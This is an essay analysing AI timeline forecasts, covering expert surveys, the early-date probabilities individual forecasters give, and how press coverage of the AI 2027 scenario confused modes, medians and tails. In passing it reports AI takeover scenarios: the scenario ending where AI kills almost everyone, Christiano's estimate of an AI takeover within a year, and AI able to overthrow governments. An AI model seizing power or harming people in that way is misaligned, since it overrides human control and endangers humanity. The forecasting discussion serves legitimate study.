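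In 2023, the pooled median wait for HLMI was 17 years among people asked for years and 34 among people asked for probabilities. That 17-year gap is larger than the shift in the combined median between any two rounds of the survey. Asking for probabilities instead of years also doubled the median respondent's wait, from 5 years to 10 for the ten percent date and from 20 to 40 for the fifty percent date.

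Narrower questions also get earlier forecasts when respondents are asked for a year instead of a probability. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople within 20 years, the median answer was 50%. Among respondents who instead gave the year when that chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose a date 20 or more years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. This is reasonable, but it makes the published date of 2047 a compromise between two differing sets of answers. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves because every round used both forms. Even the longer of the two median waits in the 2023 round, 34 years, was shorter than the combined median wait of 37 years in the 2022 round.

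### Asking about tasks or occupations

The difference between HLMI and full automation of labour is larger still. In every round from 2016 to 2023, the pooled 50% date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks, and in 2023 it was 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Some may also have interpreted the occupation question as being about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

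The order of the questions may also matter. Before answering about all occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), scientific jobs (77) and healthcare jobs (56). Someone who has just thought about the hardest case, which for many respondents was something like their own job, may well give a later date than someone who has only read the word "task".

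At the 10% point, the pooled dates for tasks and occupations are ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. The median respondents' dates are 35 to 40 years apart. The typical researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 to 10 years, but gives what looks like nearly the same event a 10% chance only within 40 to 50 years. This is a serious problem for using the survey to show that researchers take early arrival seriously, because it isn't clear that either answer is their real view. Adamczewski remarks that a purist might call expert opinion on this undefined or unstable.

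Articles that give a date from the survey mostly give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for either question. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

AI Impacts fits a full curve to each person's three answers so that it can average them across people. It uses gamma distributions, which are right-skewed curves often used to describe waiting times. The Erlang distributions that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said he might use are gamma distributions for a whole number of steps.

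A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's answers but will usually miss the third. For each respondent, AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest total squared error in probability. This method gives a miss of half a percentage point the same small penalty at any probability. Such a miss matters little near 50%, but going from 99.4% to 99.9% cuts the chance of non-arrival by a factor of six.

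Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve couldn't fit all three answers, it often fitted two very well and missed the third completely. The one it missed was always the 10% or 90% answer. One respondent put the 90% date 150 years away, but the fitted curve gave a 99.98% probability by then. Another curve, which fitted worse than about 84% of the curves for respondents who gave years, missed the 10% answer by a factor of 13 in odds, enough to turn 10% into about 1% or about 59%.

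A respondent's raw answer is a better guide than the fitted curve to what they think about the early tail. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast hardly changed, so the choice of curve doesn't explain the early pooled date for HLMI.

### Reporting a range and the disagreement

Adamczewski recommends summarizing the survey by the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance, along with the spread of opinion among respondents, instead of by its 50% year. He also combines the questions on tasks and occupations with equal weight, and uses the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published forecast for HLMI alone gives a 20% chance by 2031 and 80% by 2110.

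He has very high confidence in showing the spread, moderate confidence in merging the two questions and very low confidence in using the median. The two changes he is less sure of move the 20% date from 2031 to 2048, so the later date shouldn't replace the earlier one as the survey's early date without an argument for which question and which kind of average to use. Merging is hardest to defend for the early tail, because the typical ten percent dates for tasks and occupations are decades apart, and a date between them may not describe what either group of respondents thinks.

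Reporting two dates is better than reporting one, but it can still hide the early tail. For readers who need a very simple summary, Adamczewski suggests writing that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This leaves out the 20% chance that it comes before 2048. His slightly longer version calls arrival by 2048 unlikely and gives the 20% figure. That version is much better for anyone who has to plan for early arrival.

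His strongest recommendation, to show the spread of answers, also changes how the results look the most. In his merged results, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Some of that spread arises because respondents answered different questions, but people who answered the same question also disagreed widely. Among those who gave years for HLMI, the middle 70% put the 10% date 2 to 20 years away and the 50% date 7 to 50 years away. The 10% dates span fewer years than the 50% dates (18 against 43) but differ more in proportion, since the longest wait in that range is ten times the shortest, compared with about seven times for the 50% dates.

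For occupations, the middle 70% of answers ran from 10 to 100 years at the 10% point and from 20 to 200 at the 50% point, a factor of ten in both cases. The ten percent dates in this survey don't bunch together much more tightly than the medians, as they would if people with late medians offset them with wider forecasts. Some pairs of respondents surely share an early date, but this isn't visible in these ranges because they describe the answers at each point separately. Researchers as a group still disagree roughly as much about the ten percent date as about the median, and few seem to know it. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% answered "a lot".

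## Do short-timeline and long-timeline forecasters agree on the early dates?

Some short-timeline and long-timeline forecasters nearly agree on the early dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have debated each other since 2023. At the start, their medians were 36 years apart, but the dates by which they saw a 10% chance of transformative AI were probably two to five years apart. In November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Other people reject the early dates outright, and some disputes that sound as if they are about early arrival are about how late it could be.

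### The 2023 debate

*AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, is a three-hour written discussion between Erdil, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ajeya Cotra, who had built a model of how much computing power advanced AI would need. All three forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Their median forecasts were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

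In the discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, Cotra at 20% and Erdil at 6%. Cotra also gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs would arrive within three or four years. None of the three stated a ten percent date.

Cotra's and Kokotajlo's medians were nine years apart, but their ten percent dates were probably close. A lognormal curve through Cotra's median and early figure puts her ten percent date roughly one to two years after the debate. Kokotajlo's must come before his median of 2027, and he said he could easily see AGI happening in 2025.

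Erdil's ten percent date was later. A lognormal with a median of 40 years and a 6% chance within four years reaches 10% after about six years, near the end of 2029. The same curve gives a one in three chance of a wait longer than 75 years, the same as Erdil's estimate, and a 16% chance of a wait longer than 175 years, compared with his 20%. It therefore fits nearly all the probabilities he gave, and it is as wide as the curve for the invented forecaster B above.

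He also explained why his forecast was so wide. He gave a 50% chance that Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, which is based on computing power and on AI speeding up its own development, included most of what mattered. If so, he would roughly agree with Cotra, but otherwise he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect a much longer wait. This is the two-route forecast from earlier, with half the weight on the fast route. It implies slightly more early probability than he gave, since half of Cotra's 20% by 2027 is already 10%. His ten percent date was therefore between 2027 and 2030, depending on which of his statements one uses.

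The forecasters gave similar ten percent dates but different probabilities for any given early year. Kokotajlo's odds on AGI by 2027 were even, while Erdil's were about 16 to 1 against. Moving Erdil to 50% would have required evidence about 16 times as likely if AGI was coming by 2027 as if it wasn't. Cotra's gap with Kokotajlo was much smaller. She remarked that a gap between 25% and 50% is hard to argue about, because it could come from one modest piece of evidence that only one of them had noticed.

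These estimates are rough. Habryka and colleagues warn that the forecasters' graphs are least reliable in the tails, and Erdil said his answers about the 2027 scenario depended on what AGI meant.

### Two forecasts from early 2026

Toby Ord is unusual in having published both a fairly late median and a date by which he gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving. In his March 2026 Forethought essay, his median is 2038 and his 80% interval starts three years out, which puts his 10% date in early 2029. He also gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years. That is consistent with his other figures, since a lognormal distribution through his 10% and 50% dates reaches 20% after 4.8 years.

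Kokotajlo's chart from the same period shows a 10% chance within one year and a 50% chance within four. Ord reaches the same probabilities at 3 and 12 years, three times as long in each case. Their 10% dates are only two years apart because both are near, and Ord's wider distribution mainly affects the later dates. Kokotajlo put the chance by the start of 2029 at about 28%, and Ord put it at about 10%. Part of that gap may come from their thresholds, since Ord's requires AI to be already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

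That spring Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of full automation of AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. A lognormal curve through those two points puts his ten percent date in mid-2027. That fits his earlier estimate, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, of about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027. His ten percent date was in the same year as Kokotajlo's, though for a lower threshold, and their medians were about a year apart.

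### The revisions of November 2026

Several forecasters changed their forecasts substantially in November 2026, after the evaluation organization METR published a study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

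They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up that employees reported gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. All the group's forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a probability of between 35% and 65% that TED-AI, the threshold in Kokotajlo's chart, will arrive before 2028.

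The group's forecasts have moved much earlier since August. Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His colleague Brendan Halstead gave only a 60% chance of reaching the easier Automated Coder milestone by January 2030, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* lists Eli Lifland's median for TED-AI as 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November. Now even the least confident member gives a 35% chance by the end of 2027, so everyone in the group has a 10% date before then.

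Dwarkesh Patel, whose 2025 essay argued for "this decade or bust", also changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. One reason is how quickly AI progressed to solving famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks AI research depends even more than mathematics on persistent work on well-defined problems, because AI companies care about which methods work and have little need for new theory.

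Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has given separate figures for the arrival of superintelligence and for an AI takeover. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he gives a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his chance of an actual takeover over much the same period, which is about ten percent. The takeover figure can be lower because a system able to take over might not do so, and because people might slow down first.

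Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. But he thinks anyone who gives it no meaningful chance in 2027 is clearly mistaken.

All these updates followed the same METR study, and many of the people involved read and interview each other, so the updates are weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes of mind would be.

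### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but soon became uncomfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the study concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI may require things that faster AI research doesn't provide, such as data from other fields. People with long timelines usually doubt this second step, so evidence about the first gives them little reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

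Erdil drew the same distinction in 2023. Kokotajlo asked how he would react if AI were doing basically all the work of AI research by itself, and Erdil said he would give 95% to AGI by 2027. He added that he had taken this to mean AI running the whole company, and that he would be far below 95% if AI could automate the research but not the other work.

Tadepalli's other objections concern the first step. He points out that METR didn't rule out a large contribution from extra computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped researchers no more than before. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has almost certainly increased its computing power for experiments, because more productive researchers can make better use of them.

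He also doubts the very large speed-ups that Anthropic's employees report. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 40% of their headcount to keep the best models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, the question compared the best models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the answer probably understates the speed-up over having no AI.

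Davidson (2026) reads the evidence differently in *Updates from METR report*, updating strongly toward AI research being automated soon and moderately toward progress then accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He asks whether AI that improves AI can keep accelerating with fixed computing power. METR's results are some evidence on that question, but much weaker evidence on whether such AI would also master fields where data is scarce, which is the bottleneck Tadepalli has in mind.

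Tadepalli says superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely but doesn't give a probability, so he could mean a 30% chance or a 3% chance. His argument also moves the ten percent date less than it moves the median. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nearly every field. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten. Suppose a skeptic gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and applied Alexander's numbers to the step from there to TED-AI. The chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 would then be at least 12.5% (25% of 50%), even though the skeptic's median for that step was four years.

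### How the long camp's early tail has moved

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo again in late November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Their main disagreement was over a software-only singularity, in which AI systems make AI research so much more efficient that progress accelerates sharply even without more computing power. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence supports more. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. They agreed that this difference wasn't huge, and that a serious plan was needed at either probability.

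Erdil's median has moved steadily earlier, from about 2063 in the 2023 debate to about 2055 in a later comment on it, and then to 2045 when Ord cited it. In November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. His ten percent date has barely moved by comparison. In 2023 it was between 2027 and 2030, and in his latest figures it is between late 2027 and late 2029, though the threshold is probably harder to meet.

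As with the survey dates, the wait still got shorter. Erdil's wait for a 10% chance fell from roughly 4–6 years to roughly 1–3. His median wait fell by a similar proportion, about two-thirds, from 40 years to 14.

Kokotajlo's forecast became later between 2023 and early 2026, as Ord notes, while Erdil's became earlier. Kokotajlo's then moved back toward 2027. The odds they give to early arrival differed by a factor of 16 in 2023 and now differ by a factor of at least four. This comparison is approximate because the questions weren't identical, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

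Christiano has moved further. In 2023 Cotra thought his timelines were perhaps a bit longer than hers, which would have put his median after 2036. He now gives a one in three chance within a year, which is higher than the chance Erdil gives for the next two years.

Forecasters with late medians won't all react to the same evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close HLMI is. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company Erdil helped found. Faster-than-expected benchmark progress would move Lifland's early tail much more than that of someone who shared Mechanize's view.

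### People who reject the early dates

Some forecasters disagree about the early dates themselves, so wider uncertainty about later dates wouldn't reconcile them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, which puts his ten percent date about a decade away at the earliest. Kokotajlo now gives over 50% to the next two years.

The second question in the 2023 debate was when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. A reader commenting on *AI Timelines* gave less than 0.1% to this happening within 10 to 20 years, the lowest figure in the discussion of the debate. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so energy use would have to double every one to two years. The fastest doubling in the reader's historical figures took 18 years, and people take 5 to 10 years to build a single large power plant.

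Greenblatt strongly disagreed. He thought that vastly superhuman AI could make growth accelerate, and that large-scale fusion or structures that capture most of the sun's output were plausible within five years of AGI. The reader was extrapolating from human industry, while Greenblatt was considering what would happen if AI replaced it. But someone could give the energy outcome a probability below 0.1% and still give AGI a good chance of arriving in the same period, because a machine that can do every remote job doesn't by itself build power plants. It is hard to find a named forecaster who gives near-term transformative AI itself a probability far below 1%.

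Many skeptics give no figure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes a reader who uses AI daily at work and says that what Patel describes "is not what I am seeing at all." In 2023 another reader called it "highly unlikely" that AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs within four years, which could mean a probability of 8%, close to Erdil's view at the time, or 0.1%. The reader argued that AI lacked long-term memory and couldn't explore and revise its way through a week-long project. Kokotajlo replied that AI was already improving at both. By early 2025 Cotra thought that AI agents could do some programming tasks that take experts several hours, about twice as soon as she had expected.

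### Disagreement about the late dates

Dario Amodei said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030", which is a claim about the late end of his distribution. If "almost certainly" means at least 90%, he put at most 10% of the probability after 2030. Kokotajlo's chart a year later put about half the probability after 2030 and a tenth after 2050. The two men are usually considered part of the same camp, and both thought arrival by 2027 was possible, but they disagreed widely about how likely AI was to take longer than five or six years.

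Greenblatt disagreed with Anthropic about both the early and the later dates. He thought powerful AI was very unlikely by early 2027, at about 6%, and his 50% date for the full automation of AI research was in 2031. His 10% date was probably in 2027, so he differed most from Amodei in the middle and late parts of the distribution.

Someone who thinks AI might never reach some threshold can also give some probability to early dates. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep expanding its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. Someone could put 40% on never and another 10% on the next five years without contradiction. We would need Lee's probability for the next five years to know whether he and Cotra disagree about that period.

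### The figures side by side

Only Ord and Kokotajlo, in early 2026, published a ten percent date. A dash means the forecaster gave no such figure with that statement, and the last column shows the nearest early probability.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Threshold | Ten percent date | Median | Early probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2023 | AI can replace 99% of remote jobs | — | 2027 | 50% for AGI by 2027 |
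| Cotra | 2023 | AI can replace 99% of remote jobs | — | 2036 | about 25% within 3–4 years |
| Erdil | 2023 | AI can replace 99% of remote jobs | — | about 2063 | 6% for AGI by 2027 |
| Amodei | February 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | — | — | "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 |
| Erdil | cited by Ord in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | — | 2045 | — |
| Kokotajlo | early 2026 | TED-AI | 2027 | 2030 | 27% by 2028 |
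| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | about 20% within 5 years |
| Greenblatt | spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | — | 2031 | 25% within 2.5 years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | — | 2027 | — |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | — | — | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | — | — | 1 in 3 within a year |
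| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | — | — | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | — | before 2029 | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | — | — | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | — | 2040 | — |

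## How does confusing medians, modes and tails distort the debate?

A reader who takes a forecaster's most likely year as a firm prediction will think she is more certain than she is. If she then gives her median, which is usually later, the reader will think she has backed down. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Much of the press treated the title as a prediction, then in January 2026 reported the later dates as a retreat.

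### How the scenario got its date

The story is told in short dated episodes. During 2027 AI takes over its own development, and by December there is superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, companies and countries keep racing, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down for a few months, and the leading American AI turns out to be safe. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, that he and his co-authors feared a single ending would make readers think they were more confident than they were.

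AI 2027 was a sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". He had promised a second part about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI then hired him and he couldn't speculate freely in public, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. The team began a first draft in January 2024, when his median for AGI was 2027. Lifland's median was then 2038, according to the AI Futures Project's record of old forecasts.

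By April 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's to 2031, but they kept 2027 as the scenario's date. Lifland says that moving the events by even a year would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that the whole team still saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. They also wanted the scenario to express Kokotajlo's view alone, because they distrusted design by committee.

Step-by-step stories about the arrival of transformative AI tend to finish earlier than a median forecast. One defender of such a story's date compared it to planning a project. Someone might expect the work to take six months, but find that the steps she writes down add up to only four. The other two months are for delays, some of which she can't name in advance. A median allows for those delays, but they are hard to write into a story.

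Lifland describes a related problem. If a very surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any single month is that it doesn't happen, but there is a two in three chance that it happens at least once in three years. A scenario made only of likely steps would therefore have unrealistically few surprises, and he thinks the team probably included too few.

Readers had some excuse for taking the scenario as a prediction. The authors called it their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy", although they also called it "one of many possible futures". They mentioned in a footnote on the front page that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the introduction repeating this and explaining that 2027 had been their modal year. Almost a million people had already visited the site in its first few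 weeks, and Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance among the scenario's readers.

Some of the early coverage was careful to present arrival by 2027 as a possibility. Ross Douthat, introducing Kokotajlo on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, said that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us".

### How a later median became a retreat

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that AI progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. He added that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario was published and were now "a bit longer still". His new figure was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had criticized the scenario from the start, responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White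 House adviser, felt that someone had misled him.

At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model, and many news stories followed. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story that also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story gave the early 2030s as the new date for AI that codes autonomously, "as opposed to 2027", and 2034 for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described "about a three-year delay".

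Other outlets were less accurate. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), a story from the business magazine Inc., opens by claiming that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, humanity goes extinct in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. TechCentral.ie put the extinction in "the mid-2030s", although the Guardian had written mid-2030.

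The Guardian's reporter did include the correction further down the story, explaining that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, and quoting Kokotajlo's remark that their timelines had been longer than 2027 all along. Anyone who read only the headline and first paragraph missed this.

In late January 2026, the AI Futures Project explained what had gone wrong. The journalists had measured the change from 2027, which was a mode, to the output of a model with every input set to Lifland's median estimate. Lifland's dates are later than Kokotajlo's. The website said whose inputs they were, but journalists kept attributing the results to Kokotajlo, so the group has since made his inputs the default.

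The like-for-like changes in their AGI forecasts were these:

| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2029 |
| Lifland's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |

The authors did move their dates later. Under the group's convention that a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. "About a three-year delay" fairly described the size of the change, though The Independent's reporter reached it by comparing the wrong figures. The coverage misled readers about how sure the authors had been before and how much probability they still gave to early dates. Before the group's next revision, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end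 of 2027.

Progress also wasn't far behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had improved on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it somewhat further.

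Then, in April 2026, the group moved its medians about a year and a half earlier. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Within a year the headlines had gone from a delayed apocalypse to an imminent one. The underlying probability for the end of 2027 had roughly doubled or tripled, a large change but much smaller than the headlines suggest.

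### A mode next to a median

The group's correction itself confused a reader. One row of its highlights table gave the most likely year for AGI to arrive, 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2028 for Lifland. The next row gave their median years for a superhuman coder, 2030 and 2033. The reader asked, "How is it that your timelines for a superhuman coder are longer than AGI?"

The AI Futures Project replied that the table's first row showed a mode, the second a median, and the third the AGI medians. A commenter added that if someone who trains AI teams could be confused by the table, it was no wonder that the mass media got the predictions wrong.

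The reader's logic holds when both dates are of the same kind. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can also code as well as they do, so AGI can't arrive before AI that codes at that level. A consistent forecaster's ten percent date and median for such a coder therefore can't be later than her ten percent date and median for AGI. But her mode for AGI, the year she considers most likely, can easily come before her median for the coder. Lifland's AGI forecast has a mode of 2028 and a median of 2035, while his median for the coder is 2033.

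That first row could also mislead. Lifland's most likely year for AGI is earlier than Kokotajlo's, although Lifland's median is four years later, because his distribution is wider and skewed distributions tend to peak earlier as they widen. Someone who saw only the most likely years would conclude that Lifland had shorter timelines.

Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. Lifland said on AXRP that his medians for an automated coder and for TED-AI were three years apart, yet his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. The wait for an automated coder and the wait from then to TED-AI both have long tails, and the chance of a very long wait at either stage pushes the median for the total wait above the sum of the two separate medians.

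### Was 2027 the right year for the title?

When a critic asked whether the authors had honestly believed in 2027 or had picked a date to scare people, Kokotajlo answered, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." It is harder to say whether it was wise to build a public warning around a year that the authors thought more likely than not to pass without AGI.

Lifland defends concrete forecasts on the grounds that, although vague ones are more likely to be true, a detailed one gives other people something to dispute and build on. A defender of the title argued that a prominent forecaster should warn people about serious risks that could come much sooner than they expect, even if the odds are below 50%. The co-authors also argued that a most likely year is a fair choice if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and they are open about it. Lifland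 admits that the title drew more attention to the exact date than the co-authors had anticipated, but he thinks many readers moved in the right direction, toward believing that AGI could come quickly.

The critics worried about what would happen after 2027. A veteran writer on AI risk said the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. Another critic thought most people can only treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing or a certainty, so publicizing the scenario would lead them to expect it. When it didn't happen, they would dismiss later warnings that deserved more weight. A third said 2030 would have startled the general public just as much and stayed relevant for longer. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord similarly expects some people to write off the whole field in 2027 because so many outlets presented an illustrative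 scenario as a precise prediction.

Another reader thought the year in the title "AI 2027" hardly mattered. In this view, nobody will object to the title if AI has plainly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, and if it hasn't, people would have criticized the title "AI 2029" too. After the advances of 2026, extraordinary AI by the end of 2027 looks much more likely than it did a year ago.

Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", to match his 2021 post. His third choice was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", the only alternative he now thinks would have been better than the title they used. But only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence looks like, and most of it covers how and when superintelligence arrives. The veteran critic hadn't complained before publication because he thought it would do no good. A member of the team told him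 they would probably have changed the title if he had complained.

Setting the story in 2027 seems defensible, since it had to happen in some year and no other year was more likely. The title did more harm because it gave a year without a probability. Readers supplied their own, and a footnote couldn't correct that for people who never opened the page. Arrival in 2027 wouldn't vindicate the title as a prediction either, because the authors gave that year less than even odds when they chose the title.

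### The same mistakes in other arguments

People often answer "it could come soon" with "it will probably take longer". In his criticism of the scenario, Marcus gives "some very small probability" that the future goes exactly as described and a "vastly higher probability" that it doesn't. That is true of any detailed story, because every added detail makes the whole less likely. Lifland recalls giving only about 10–20% to the specific goals that the AI develops in the scenario. But the low probability of that exact story is little evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027 by some other path. To dispute an early warning, a critic needs to give the early date a lower probability than the forecaster does, because the forecaster may already agree that a later date is more likely.

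Others treat a median, or even a mode, as a deadline. Calling transformative AI "postponed" or "delayed" implies that its arrival was scheduled. Ord writes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but that most take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see half of her median dates pass without the event. The chance of arrival by the mode can be lower still. Kokotajlo's chart from early 2026 peaked in 2028 but showed only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so on that forecast a deadline set at the peak had about a three-in-four chance of being missed.

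If such a date passed, the forecast would also change less than people imagine. In his chart, Kokotajlo put 28% on the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35% on the next one. Suppose the current term ends without TED-AI and he has learned nothing else. Half of the remaining 72 percentage points is 36, slightly more than the 35 he put on the next term, so his new median falls just after that term ends, in early 2033. It would then be about four years away, as it was in early 2026.

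A third mistake is to treat an outcome that can't be ruled out as one that is expected. The Inc. story is an extreme case, but sympathetic writers do it too. In his summary of the November 2026 debate, Patel reports that Kokotajlo puts the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. A few lines later he writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo may well expect that, but it doesn't follow from the probability, which covers two years and a level of capability below superintelligence.

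Companies add to this confusion when they give dates without probabilities. Redwood Research points out that some of Anthropic's statements about powerful AI by early 2027 use phrases like "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50%, while others give a different impression. It isn't clear what probability Anthropic had in mind, so if 2027 passes without powerful AI, nobody can say how wrong its forecast was.

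The last mistake is to infer from a late median that early arrival is unlikely. After Kokotajlo gave his figure of around 2030, Marcus wrote, "AGI is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was." A few weeks later, Kokotajlo's own forecast put the chance of AGI arriving in that term at more than one in four. Marcus has long argued that current methods won't lead to AGI, and if he is right, the chance is much lower. But his claim has to rest on that argument, because Kokotajlo's median is almost no evidence against AGI arriving that early.

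In 2021, Lifland's median for transformative AI was 2060, but he gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who knew only the median could easily have concluded that he saw no need to prepare for the 2030s. A year later, his median was about 2050, and he put the chance of arrival by 2036 at about 20%.

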